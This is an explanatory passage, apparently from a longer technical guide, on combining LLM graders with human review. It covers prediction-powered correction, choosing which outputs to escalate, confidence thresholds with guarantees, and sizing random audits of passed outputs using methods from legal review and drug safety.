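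GEMBA, a translation grader based on a language model, scored all the available outputs, which made its margins of error very narrow. Without the PPI correction, its 95% intervals for the difference between two systems contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Scoring more outputs narrows an interval but doesn't move it closer to the true difference. With the correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

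Gao and colleagues propose the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio for choosing between graders. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in the grader's scores. The ratio is the average of these squares over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means a team could get the same precision with about 40% fewer human labels, if the grader scores many more outputs than people do. The formula for effective sample size expresses the same relationship, because if 60 labels give the precision of 100, each counts as 1.67 labels.

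The ratio squares the correlation, so a grader that consistently prefers the worse translation also scores well. That is correct for this purpose because the weight λ can be negative, but a grader with a high ratio may be useless without the correction. The graders that saved the most labels often did not rank highest on the usual measures of agreement between system rankings. A grader may also predict absolute scores well but differences in scores poorly. For example, it might recognize that some texts are hard to translate but be unable to tell which of two translations is better. A team should therefore measure the correlation on whichever quantity it plans to report.

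People should label both systems' outputs for the same inputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that using different inputs for the two systems would raise the variance of the human-only comparison by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset, and the variance of the comparison with PPI by 11% to 167%. In their simulations, the standard test with PPI could give too many false positives when there were few labels. For small samples they recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those produced by randomly flipping the signs of the individual differences.

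### Labels where the grader predicts worst

Uniform random sampling puts most of the labels on outputs whose human scores the grader predicts well. Kim avoids this with a two-stage design. The grader first scores every output, and people then label some of them. The team decides in advance how likely each kind of output is to be chosen for labeling. Weighting the labels to account for these probabilities keeps the estimate right on average, even if the grader predicts human scores badly.

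The design starts from *n*\*, the number of labels the team would want if it had no grader. If every output has the same chance of selection, Kim's formula is equivalent to the formula for effective sample size, solved for the number of human labels. For a target of 200 and a grader with a ρ² of 0.70, a team that grades 2,000 outputs needs 65 human labels. It would need at least *n*\*(1 − ρ²), or 60 in this case, however many outputs it graded. With the example grader, the same target would take about 159 labels.

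The second part of the design lets the probability of human labeling differ between outputs. In Kim's example, a team has 500 outputs whose human scores the grader predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 whose scores it predicts poorly (ρ² = 0.3). To match the precision of 200 human labels, the team needs as few as 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. If human scores vary equally in both groups, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(1 − ρ²), so the second group gets almost twice as many labels.

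Kim compares the best allocation with a design that needs 195 labels for the same precision, 150 of the first kind and 45 of the second. Few teams would choose that design, because it puts most of the labels where the grader is already reliable. By Kim's formula, a uniform random sample would need about 101 labels, so the best allocation saves only seven. Across the cases Kim examined, the saving over a uniform sample was at most 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other.

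The saving can be much larger when faults are rare, because human verdicts then vary far more in some groups than in others. In the example batch, 31% of flagged outputs are faulty, compared with fewer than 1% of passed outputs, so human verdicts are much less certain for flagged outputs. The most efficient way to divide 200 labels is to label about 88 of the 275 flagged outputs and 112 of the 1,725 passed ones. Those 200 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 437 random ones, compared with 251 if the 200 outputs were sampled uniformly. This gain is more than the factor of two that Dorner and colleagues derived, which applies only to uniform sampling.

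That figure is less reliable than it looks because the 112 passed outputs will contain only one faulty output on average, and more than a third of the time they will contain none. When they contain none, the estimate leaves out the grader's false passes, and the usual formula gives a margin of error that is too narrow. A cautious team would read more of the passed outputs than the formula calls for.

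Kim's design also needs an estimate of ρ² before the study begins. If a small pilot overestimates ρ², the team will collect too few labels and miss its target precision, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The team also has to fix its sampling plan in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most PPI methods for evaluation assume that the choice of what to label does not depend on earlier human verdicts. A team that uses those verdicts to choose which outputs to label next needs a method designed for that.

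Another option is to keep the sample random but use the grader only where it helps. Xu and Sun (2026) note in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. One cause is that a grader may be informative on some outputs and misleading on others. If its scores rise with human scores on short answers but fall as human scores rise on long ones, the overall correlation can be zero, in which case the tuned formula gives the grader no weight. Their method identifies the outputs on which the grader is informative and applies the correction only to those. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the team applies the same filter to labeled and unlabeled outputs.

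Changing what people label may also help. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search for documents and then answer a question from them. Such a system should answer correctly when the search succeeds and decline to answer when it fails. Labels for whether the search had succeeded gave more information about how often a system did this than labels for whether the final answer was correct. Two systems with nearly the same share of correct answers could also differ widely in how often they behaved as intended, so a precise estimate of the first number would have been a poor guide to the second.

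## Choosing which outputs people still read

Correcting a system's average score doesn't show which outputs are faulty. A team that has to stop individual faults can use its reading time on the outputs the grader is most likely to have misjudged. Sending these outputs to a person for a verdict is called escalation.

To decide which outputs to escalate, the team needs a confidence score for each of the grader's verdicts. The team then uses labeled outputs to choose a threshold, accepts the verdicts that score above it, and has people read the rest. In the example batch, people already read everything the grader flags, so escalation adds the outputs the grader passed with low confidence.

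### Measuring the grader's confidence

The simplest way to measure confidence is to prompt the grader to rate its own. A team can also use the probability the grader assigns to its verdict, run the grader several times and count how often it gives the same verdict, or check whether different graders agree.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested the first two methods on GPT-4-turbo, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Both measures were off by about 22 percentage points on average, usually because the model was too confident. Overconfidence alone does little harm if a team sets its threshold from labeled data, because the team can set it higher. It matters more whether wrong verdicts get lower confidence than right ones. When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one, the model's stated confidence was higher for the right one only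 about 55% of the time, and the probability measure was higher for it 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Jung and colleagues did better with a method called Simulated Annotators. The model is given five examples of one person's past choices and predicts that person's next choice. It repeats this for five people, and the average probability serves as the confidence. This raised the figure from 64% to 72%. Using examples with randomly assigned labels gave 71%, so most of the gain seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

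Repeated runs can show that a grader gives inconsistent verdicts, but they can't reveal a mistake it makes every time. For comparisons of two answers, *SCOPE* (2026) combines the judge's preferences from both orders so that a bias toward the first answer isn't mistaken for confidence. Disagreement between graders is also a useful warning, but it misses the many errors they share.

### The cost of catching one more fault

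The example batch has 100 false passes if people read nothing and 15 if they read the 14% of outputs that the grader flags. Reading a random 14% would leave about 86. To catch all of the remaining 15, people would have to read every output the grader didn't flag. Changing the threshold trades more reading for fewer false passes, or the reverse, while a better confidence measure leaves fewer false passes for the same amount of reading.

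Suppose a stricter setting catches 95 of the 100 faulty outputs but also flags 475 sound ones. People then have to read 570 outputs, which takes 57 hours instead of 27.5. The table assumes they catch every fault in the outputs they read.

| Setting | Outputs read | Hours | False passes | Extra time per extra fault caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 275 | 27.5 | 15 | 19 minutes |
| Stricter | 570 | 57 | 5 | 3 hours |
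| People read everything | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 29 hours |

The stricter setting averages 36 minutes per fault, but the last ten faults take the team 29.5 more hours to catch, or about three hours each. That is still much less than the 11.5 hours per fault it would take to read passed outputs at random. With the audit, labels and upkeep included, the stricter setting reduces the net review saving from about 60% to 45.5%.

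Whether three hours is too much depends on what a missed fault costs. If an hour of reading costs $50, each of the ten extra faults costs about $150 to catch, so the stricter setting is worth using when a missed fault does more than $150 of damage. If a missed fault does more than about $1,430 of damage, it would be worth paying people to read everything, and the grader would save no reading. These thresholds are higher if reviewers miss some faults, rising to about $180 and $1,790 if reviewers catch 80% of the faults in what they read.

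Reading one output takes six minutes and costs $5, so it is worth reading if the chance of a fault times the damage it would do exceeds $5. That chance would have to be above 25% for a clumsy sentence that does $20 of damage, but only above 0.05% for a wrong drug dose that does $10,000 of damage. A team whose outputs carry different risks should therefore use different thresholds instead of one for the whole batch.

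A random sample of 500 labeled outputs is too small to choose between the two settings. It would contain about 25 faults, and the stricter setting would catch only two or three more of them.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that looks good on labeled data may have done well by luck. Jung and colleagues allow for this with a statistical safety margin. Their method guarantees that, with a chosen level of confidence, the judge's accepted verdicts will agree with people at least as often as the team requires. It works as follows:

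1. People label a sample of comparisons, about 500 in most of the experiments, and the judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the team counts how often the judge disagrees with people among the verdicts above it.
3. From that count, the team calculates an upper bound, the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible.
4. The team keeps lowering the threshold as long as the upper bound stays within the limit, and uses the last threshold that met it.

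For example, suppose the limit is 10% disagreement and 250 verdicts are above a threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 15 of them (6%), the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 8.4%, and the threshold is acceptable. With 20 disagreements (8%), the bound is about 10.7%, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is below 10%.

The safety margin made a large difference in tests on summaries of online posts. Jung and colleagues split the data at random 1,000 times and required 90% agreement. Their method met this target in 91% of the splits while judging 56% of the comparisons. Choosing GPT-4's threshold without a safety margin met the target in only 48%, and trusting GPT-4's own probabilities did so in 42%. The full method starts with a cheap model and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones to save computing costs. People would still have to judge the 44% of comparisons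 that no model decided.

Stricter agreement targets leave people with much more to read. In a test on chatbot conversations, the method judged 91% of comparisons at a target of 75% agreement, 72% at 80%, 55% at 85% and 32% at 90%.

The guarantee assumes that the labeled sample resembles the outputs the judge will later grade. The chatbot test was designed to break this assumption. It used labels for some models' answers to set thresholds for other models' answers, and the method still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits. But all the conversations came from the same dataset, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work when users start making new kinds of request.

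Jung and colleagues also expect disagreement to rise as confidence falls. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that this pattern breaks down when a judge has to choose the best of many answers. With ten answers, the original approach met its target in 48% to 79% of data splits, when it should have done so in 90%. Using one set of thresholds to make a shortlist and another to choose from it raised this to between 90% and 97%. A team can check whether the pattern holds in its own labeled data by grouping verdicts by confidence and comparing the groups' error rates.

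The larger problem for catching faults is that the guarantee covers agreement, so the grader that passes everything could meet a 90% target on the example batch without catching any faults. The team should apply the method only to outputs the grader passes, and limit the share of those that are faulty. That share is 0.9% at the original setting and 0.35% at the stricter one.

Such a low share is hard to guarantee. Of 500 randomly chosen labeled outputs, the stricter setting would pass about 358. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of passes are faulty, the team would have to find no faults in those 358. That would happen less than a third of the time, even though the true share of faulty passes is well under 1%.

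### Looking things up before asking a person

Some uncertain verdicts need more evidence, which a grader may be able to find on its own. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested this on factual questions. Their judge first grades an answer without looking anything up. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and grades the answer again. If its confidence is still too low, it leaves the answer for a person. The researchers set both confidence thresholds on labeled data to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts.

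Letting the judge search the web greatly reduced the number of answers left for people to read. With a 20% error limit, one small judge could decide 7% of the answers in one set of questions from memory, but 82% when it could search. In 14% to 29% of cases, however, searching made the judge less certain.

The share of answers the judge could decide fell quickly as the error limit became stricter. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, another small model, on an easier and a harder set of questions.

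| Error limit for accepted verdicts | Decided automatically, TriviaQA | Decided automatically, HotpotQA |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 100% | 86% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 5% | 21% | 2% |

At a 5% error limit, people would need to check about four-fifths of the easier answers and almost all of the harder ones. Stronger judges would probably leave fewer for people to check. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every test, including when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and got many different pages. However, another language model produced the reference labels in the main tests by comparing each answer with a known correct one, so the labels may contain errors. The limit also combines false passes with false alarms, so a team that needs to catch faults would again have to limit false passes separately.

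The mathematical guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments searched many pairs for the one that left the fewest answers undecided. Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for this search. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) develops similar limits for several judges working together.

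### Replacing one rater of several

Teams that collect several ratings for each output can reduce human work while still having people read every output. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tested this on ten rating tasks from earlier studies, such as judging whether a code summary was accurate. They replaced one human rating per item with GPT-4's, starting with the items on which GPT-4 was most confident. They stopped when agreement among the raters became significantly different from agreement among people alone.

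Replacing one human rater with GPT-4 saved between 9% and 33% of all human ratings, depending mostly on the number of raters. In seven of the ten tasks, GPT-4 could replace one rater on every item, which saves a third of the ratings if there are three raters but only 9% if there are 11. In the other three tasks, it could replace one rater on only the 50% to 60% of items it was most confident about, which saved 16.5% to 30%.

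A lack of significant change is weak evidence that the replacement did no harm, especially since one task had only 40 items. In another task, raters decided whether a code change had fixed a problem reported by a bug-finding tool. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.80 between the two human raters but averaged 0.15 between people and the three best models. Replacing half of one rater's work with GPT-4 still passed the test. Ahmed and colleagues suggest first checking whether several models agree with one another, because models tended to agree with people on the tasks where the models agreed among themselves.

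The researchers also considered replacing every human rater on selected items but advised against it. On most tasks, even the 10% of verdicts with the highest confidence included some that differed from the human majority. A team like the one in the example has only one reader per output, so when it accepts a grader's verdict, nobody reads that output.

### Confident mistakes

Escalation can't catch a mistake the grader is confident about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) shows how common such mistakes can be. The team, at Google DeepMind, had an AI system use web searches to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The system checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. People judged the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower.

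The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences, while the majority verdict of several human raters was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. But only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were among the 280 sentences, so people never reviewed the other 125, more than half of the total.

Escalating more sentences would not have solved this. The AI was usually more accurate than the raters on the sentences where it was more confident, and with thresholds above about 74%, the combination was no better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

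A follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had less success with questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and sending uncertain cases to people raised this to 69.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people could have added almost nine points. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

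On the deception tasks, which included spotting sabotage by an AI agent, confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. The raters were members of the public, and experts might have added more. People and the AI also differed in what they caught. In one deception task, for example, people tended to notice social manipulation, while the AI noticed technical threats. A team that finds such a pattern can send certain kinds of output to people regardless of the grader's confidence. It has to rely on random checks of passed outputs to catch confident mistakes that follow no known pattern.

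Escalated outputs are often hard for people to judge too. Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts on each chatbot comparison. On average, 90% of raters agreed with the majority on the cases the researchers' method had decided, and 82% on the cases it had left undecided. One hurried reading may therefore not be enough to judge an escalated output.

### Reading without seeing the grader's verdict

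Escalation also fails if the reader just follows the grader. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving separate groups of raters different amounts of information from the AI fact-checker. On low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, raters without help were right 61.5% of the time. Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse, despite several warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Those who saw the verdict with a confidence score also did worse. Seeing the verdict alone had no statistically clear effect.

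Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning raised raters' accuracy from 71% to about 85% when the AI was right, but losses when it was wrong offset this gain, so there was no clear improvement overall. Showing raters only the search results and selected quotations raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

Combining AI verdicts with those of raters who had seen this evidence was 91.3% accurate overall, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unaided ratings were collected earlier. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combination reached 90.3% with the raters unaided. The evidence no longer helped those raters, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

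Xu and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where it had little confidence. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI was right and by a statistically unclear 5 points when it was wrong. The researchers attribute the difference to overreliance, but people did no worse with the wrong suggestions than without them, and those questions may have been harder. The researchers also noticed that people tended to adopt the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

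*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but it leaves open whether experts would be influenced less. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that earlier scores can compromise an LLM judge's independence too, so a second automated grader shouldn't see the first one's score either.

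In the example batch, readers who follow the grader's verdict would do the most damage on the 295 outputs that the stricter setting adds to the reading. The grader originally passed all of these, and ten are faulty. If readers see "pass, low confidence" and accept it for half of those ten, the extra 29.5 hours of reading will catch only five faults, or about six hours per fault.

Deference also spoils the reference labels, because a reader who copied every one of the grader's verdicts would make its catch rate appear to be 100%. Readers should record their own verdict before they see the grader's. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide before they saw AI advice reduced overreliance. The team can then show readers what the grader flagged and let them change their verdict, as long as it saves both versions. Readers can still correct errors they missed this way, though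 it takes longer than going straight to the sentence the grader marked.

Readers who know that their queue contains only flagged outputs can infer the grader's verdict even if it is hidden. To prevent this, the example team can mix its 275 flagged outputs with the 300 passed ones it already reads as random checks. About 15% of the combined queue would be faulty, and readers could not infer the verdict from an output being in the queue.

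## Sizing and running the human audit sample

A team can't learn how many faults a grader misses by reading the outputs it flags, because the missed faults are all in the outputs it passed. User complaints reveal only the faults that users notice and report. To estimate the total, the team relies on its random audit sample of passed outputs. Kim notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many outputs people should review. Law and medicine have dealt with similar problems for longer, and some of their rules are easy to borrow.

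### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face this problem when search terms or software discard most of a document collection. Their standard check is the elusion test, in which a reviewer reads a random sample of the discarded documents and calculates the elusion rate, the share that is relevant. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, explains that the test is popular partly because relevant documents can be so rare that a useful sample of the whole collection would be very large. For a grader, the elusion rate is the share of passed outputs that are faulty. In the example batch it is 15 ÷ 1,725, or 0.9%.

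A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. In the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius read 2,397 discarded documents in 2023 and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The special master, appointed by the court to settle disputes over documents, applied this rate to all 662,502 discarded documents and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. The search under test had produced only 54 documents. The estimate is very rough because the sample contained only two relevant documents, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

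O2COOL then proposed another search term, which found 28 more relevant documents, none of them in the sample. The special master treated this as a reason to doubt the elusion test. But the sample covered 0.4% of the discarded documents and would have missed all 28 about nine times in ten, so this is weak evidence against it. The result does show that random sampling is a poor way to find particular faults, so a team needs targeted searches for that, as well as a random sample to estimate how many faults got through.

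The special master's order gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which the two sides might agree to stop searching. A grader that passed everything would meet that standard on any batch with fewer than 2% faulty outputs. A team should therefore use the faults found in the audit and those the grader caught to estimate the grader's catch rate.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), set out a procedure for this. A company that used software in its review had to sample 500 documents it had identified as relevant, 500 that people had read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. An expert then read all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. After scaling each sample up to the size of its group, the company estimated recall, or the catch rate:

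recall = relevant documents found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected by people + wrongly excluded by software)

The second group is easy to forget. Suppose the example team's reviewers wrongly release five of the 85 faulty outputs that the grader flagged, so the whole process stops 80 of the 100 faults. If the team audited only passed outputs, it would miss those five and estimate the catch rate as 80 ÷ (80 + 15), or 84%, instead of 80%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of the same overestimate in legal review. Rereading 50 of the 195 released outputs would take five hours and give the team a rough check on its reviewers.

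### How many passed outputs to read

If a share *p* of the passed outputs is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a random sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result known as the rule of three. If a team reads a random sample of 300 passed outputs and finds no faults, it can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 1% of all passed outputs are faulty.

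Drug safety researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that it can overstate how often an unobserved side effect occurs. The rule gives an upper bound, so after 300 clean readings the true fault rate may be lower than 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the example team's readers catch only 80% of faults, the bound after 300 clean readings rises from 1% to 1.25%.

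An audit of 300 of the example team's 1,725 passed outputs would find 2.6 false passes on average, and only about one such audit in 18 would find none. The table shows what the team could conclude from different results.

| False passes found in 300 | Estimated total in 1,725 | 95% upper bound | Upper bound as a number of outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 17 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.6% | 27 |
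| 2 | 12 | 2.1% | 36 |
| 3 | 17 | 2.6% | 45 |
| 6 | 35 | 3.9% | 68 |

These bounds are slightly too high because they don't account for the audit covering a sixth of the passed outputs. With three false passes, a more exact calculation gives a little over 40 outputs instead of 45.

An audit of this size measures the catch rate only roughly, so the team can rule out a very bad grader but can't tell a good one from a mediocre one. If the audit finds three false passes, the estimated total among all passed outputs is 17, and the estimated catch rate is 85 ÷ (85 + 17), or 83%. If the true total is 45, the catch rate is 65%. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), required a more precise estimate, with a sample large enough to measure recall to within three percentage points, up to a limit of 2,500 discarded documents.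 For that precision, the example team would have to read about 1,400 of its 1,725 passed outputs, which would use up most of the time the grader saves.

Pooling audits across releases improves the estimate with less work. Four releases with 300 audited outputs each give 1,200 readings and about ten false passes, as long as the system, grader and inputs stay the same. The audited outputs, together with the flagged ones that people read anyway, can also serve as labels for PPI.

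### Rare and severe failures

A false-pass share of 1% may be tolerable for clumsy wording but not for wrong drug doses. To show that fewer than one passed output in 1,000 has a severe fault, people would have to read 3,000 passed outputs and find no severe faults. That would take 300 hours, and the whole batch contains only 2,000 outputs. Even if the team read all 1,725 passed outputs and found none, it could only say that the rate in similar future outputs is probably below 0.17%.

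Ten releases at 300 readings each would supply the 3,000, but the bound would apply to the average over those releases. If a new kind of severe fault first appeared in the tenth release, only that release's 300 readings could reveal it.

When severe faults can occur only in certain outputs, it is often best to read all of those outputs. Suppose 100 of the passed outputs mention a drug dose. A random audit of 300 would include about 17 of them, and finding no faults in those 17 would only rule out fault rates above about 16% in that category. Reading all 100 takes ten hours and leaves only the faults that the readers miss.

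**Planted errors** help when there are too many risky outputs to read in full. If the grader catches all of 60 planted dose errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on its miss rate for such errors, or about one missed for every 19 caught. If people then confirm ten real dose errors among the flagged outputs, the expected number missed is at most about 0.5. This assumes that real errors are no harder to catch than planted ones, which may be optimistic.

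**Sampling by risk** draws from all passed outputs but takes a larger share of the risky ones. Suppose 345 of the 1,725 passed outputs are of a risky type and contain 12 of the 15 false passes. If the team reads 150 of these and 150 of the other 1,380, it will find five or six false passes on average, about twice as many as with a uniform sample of 300. To estimate the total number of false passes, the team counts each one found among the risky outputs as 2.3 and each one found among the others as 9.2. This estimate is about as precise as one from a uniform sample of 470. If the team guesses wrong about which outputs are risky, the estimate will still be right on average but less precise.

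Researchers have automated this idea to estimate how often a language model fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures were concentrated in certain kinds of input. Its method repeatedly shifts sampling toward those inputs and weights the results to correct for the shift. It keeps some ordinary inputs so that no result gets an extreme weight. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave similar estimates to 10,000 ordinary ones for most of the harmful requests tested. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same model but spends more of the sampling on partly written answers that look likely to end in a failure.

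These methods reduce the number of outputs a team has to generate and score, but they still depend on a reliable way to recognize each failure. If only a person can do that, someone has to read every output in the smaller sample.

### Drawing and reading the sample

For an ordinary release, the procedure could be:

1. After the grader has scored the batch, a program selects passed outputs at random and records each one's chance of selection.
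2. The program mixes them with the flagged outputs and hides the grader's verdicts.
3. A reader who knows the subject records a verdict on each output.
4. A second reader independently judges every audited output that the first called faulty, along with a random 10% of those the first accepted.
5. If the two disagree, they check the criteria and source material together, and a third person decides any case they can't settle.
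6. The team calculates the upper bound, stores the verdicts with the version numbers of the system and the grader, and looks for other outputs with the same faults.

The second reader matters because the counts are so small that one mistaken report of a false pass would raise the upper bound from 36 outputs to 45. The second reader also has to see some accepted outputs, because rereading just the reported faults could only lower the count.

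Weighting matters whenever the team reads a larger share of one group than another. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyze data, includes a blind human audit of 450 answers, half of which its LLM judge had marked correct and half incorrect. People found 22 wrong answers among the 225 that the judge had passed, and nine correct ones among the 225 it had rejected. Without weighting, the judge caught 216 of 238 wrong answers, or 91%. But if it normally passed four answers out of five, each passed answer in the audit would represent four times as many answers as each rejected one, and the catch rate would be 71%.

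The estimate of the false-pass rate must include only outputs selected by the random draw. Suppose the team also reads 50 passed outputs because users complained about them, and 20 are faulty. Adding these to a random audit with three false passes in 300 would give 23 in 350, raising the estimate from 1% to 6.6%. Outputs that the team reads because the grader had low confidence must be left out for the same reason. The team should still fix the faults it finds in these targeted checks and add them to its test cases.

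### Checking the results before the audit is finished

The rule of three assumes that the team decides on 300 readings and does the calculation once. A team that checks after every output and stops when the result looks good will stop too often on a lucky run. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) simulated 200 audits with up to 3,000 outputs each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every output. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits.

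If the team plans only a few checks, a stricter confidence level is enough. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* extends the rule of three to other confidence levels. With three planned checks, the team can replace 3 ÷ *n* with 4.1 ÷ *n*, so 300 clean readings give a bound of 1.4% instead of 1%.

Ameur and colleagues use a betting method for continual checking. A team that wants to show that fewer than 2% of passed outputs are faulty starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each audited output at odds that would be fair if exactly 2% were faulty. With a stake of 0.9, each sound output multiplies the money by 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.018, and each faulty one by 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118. If 2% or more of the outputs were faulty, the chance of the money ever reaching $20 would be at most one in 20. The team can therefore check after every output and stop as soon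 as it has $20.

Reaching $20 takes 168 sound outputs in a row, compared with 150 in an audit of fixed size. If one output is faulty, the team needs about 288 sound ones, while a fixed audit would need about 237 readings in total.

The full method tests every possible failure rate, bets in both directions and tries several stakes at once. It also uses the outputs that nobody read. The amount at issue in each bet is:

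*W* = *m* − θ + (*R* ÷ φ) × (*Y* − *m*)

Here θ is the failure rate under test, *m* is the predicted chance of a fault and φ is the output's chance of selection. *R* is 1 if a person read the output and 0 if not, and *Y* is 1 if that person found a fault. As in PPI, the human verdicts cancel any error in the prediction on average. The stake must stay below the lowest chance of selection, so evidence builds up slowly when people read only a small share of the outputs. In 99.5% of the 200 simulated audits, the method's intervals contained the true value at every check, but they ended up wider than ordinary ones.

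*CELEUS* (2026) also evaluates one item at a time and stops once the interval is narrow enough. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of human labels such methods need. Their program can select any output, but is more likely to select those whose human verdict is hard to predict. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

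An ordinary random sample of fixed size would need fewer than 400 labels for a 95% interval of that width, even without a judge. Being able to stop at any time therefore takes many more labels, and a team that audits once per release has little reason to collect them. Optimizing which outputs to label may not help much. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, uniform selection had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation.

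Continual checking suits a product that produces outputs all the time. But the guarantee holds only while the system stays the same and its tasks are independent and come from the same source. After an update, the team has to start again with $1.

### When earlier test results stop holding

A grader's error rates may not carry over to a new system. In an analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three LLM judges assessing web agents recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore score too low. The analysis doesn't show that length itself was the cause, since longer runs may differ in other ways.

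Correcting the scores of four partly simulated agents with a single pair of error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points. The ranking was never fully correct in 250 attempts. With random human audits of each agent's own runs, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent.

In another simulation, auditing the new outputs gave a much more accurate success rate than enlarging the old test set. The researchers sorted runs into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 old labels, the corrected success rate was off by 7.7 points on average. Reading a random 12% of the new runs reduced the average error to about two points. The researchers have not yet tested the procedure on real agents with live judges.

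A drop in the catch rate can also look like an improvement in the system. Suppose the example team's next release still has 100 faulty outputs, but they are of a new kind and the grader catches only 60. It then flags 250 outputs instead of 275, a change well within the normal variation between releases. If the team corrects the score with the old error rates, the estimated share of faulty outputs falls from 5% to 3.3%, even though false passes have risen from 15 to 40. An audit of 300 passed outputs would find about seven false passes on average, compared with two or three before.

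Graders that a team has trained for the job may quickly become less accurate as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick the correct one of two answers. On math problems, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on the newer answers improved accuracy in every case, by up to 7.6 points, and the retrained judges were almost as accurate on the old answers as the original judges.

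New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to ten points. A team that tests its grader on new answers to familiar questions will probably overestimate how well it handles new questions. The study covered only trained judges, so the drops may differ for a large model that follows a written prompt.

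*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity. Agreement between its LLM judges and people varied with how a request was framed and was lowest for covert requests, on which people also agreed least with one another. The two judges gave the same verdict 96% of the time, but each agreed with the human majority only about 91% of the time, so checking one judge against the other would have overstated its agreement with people.

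What a team has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the team can reuse | New human work |
|---|---|---|
| New grader version or prompt | Stored outputs with human labels, if nobody used them for tuning | Normal audit |
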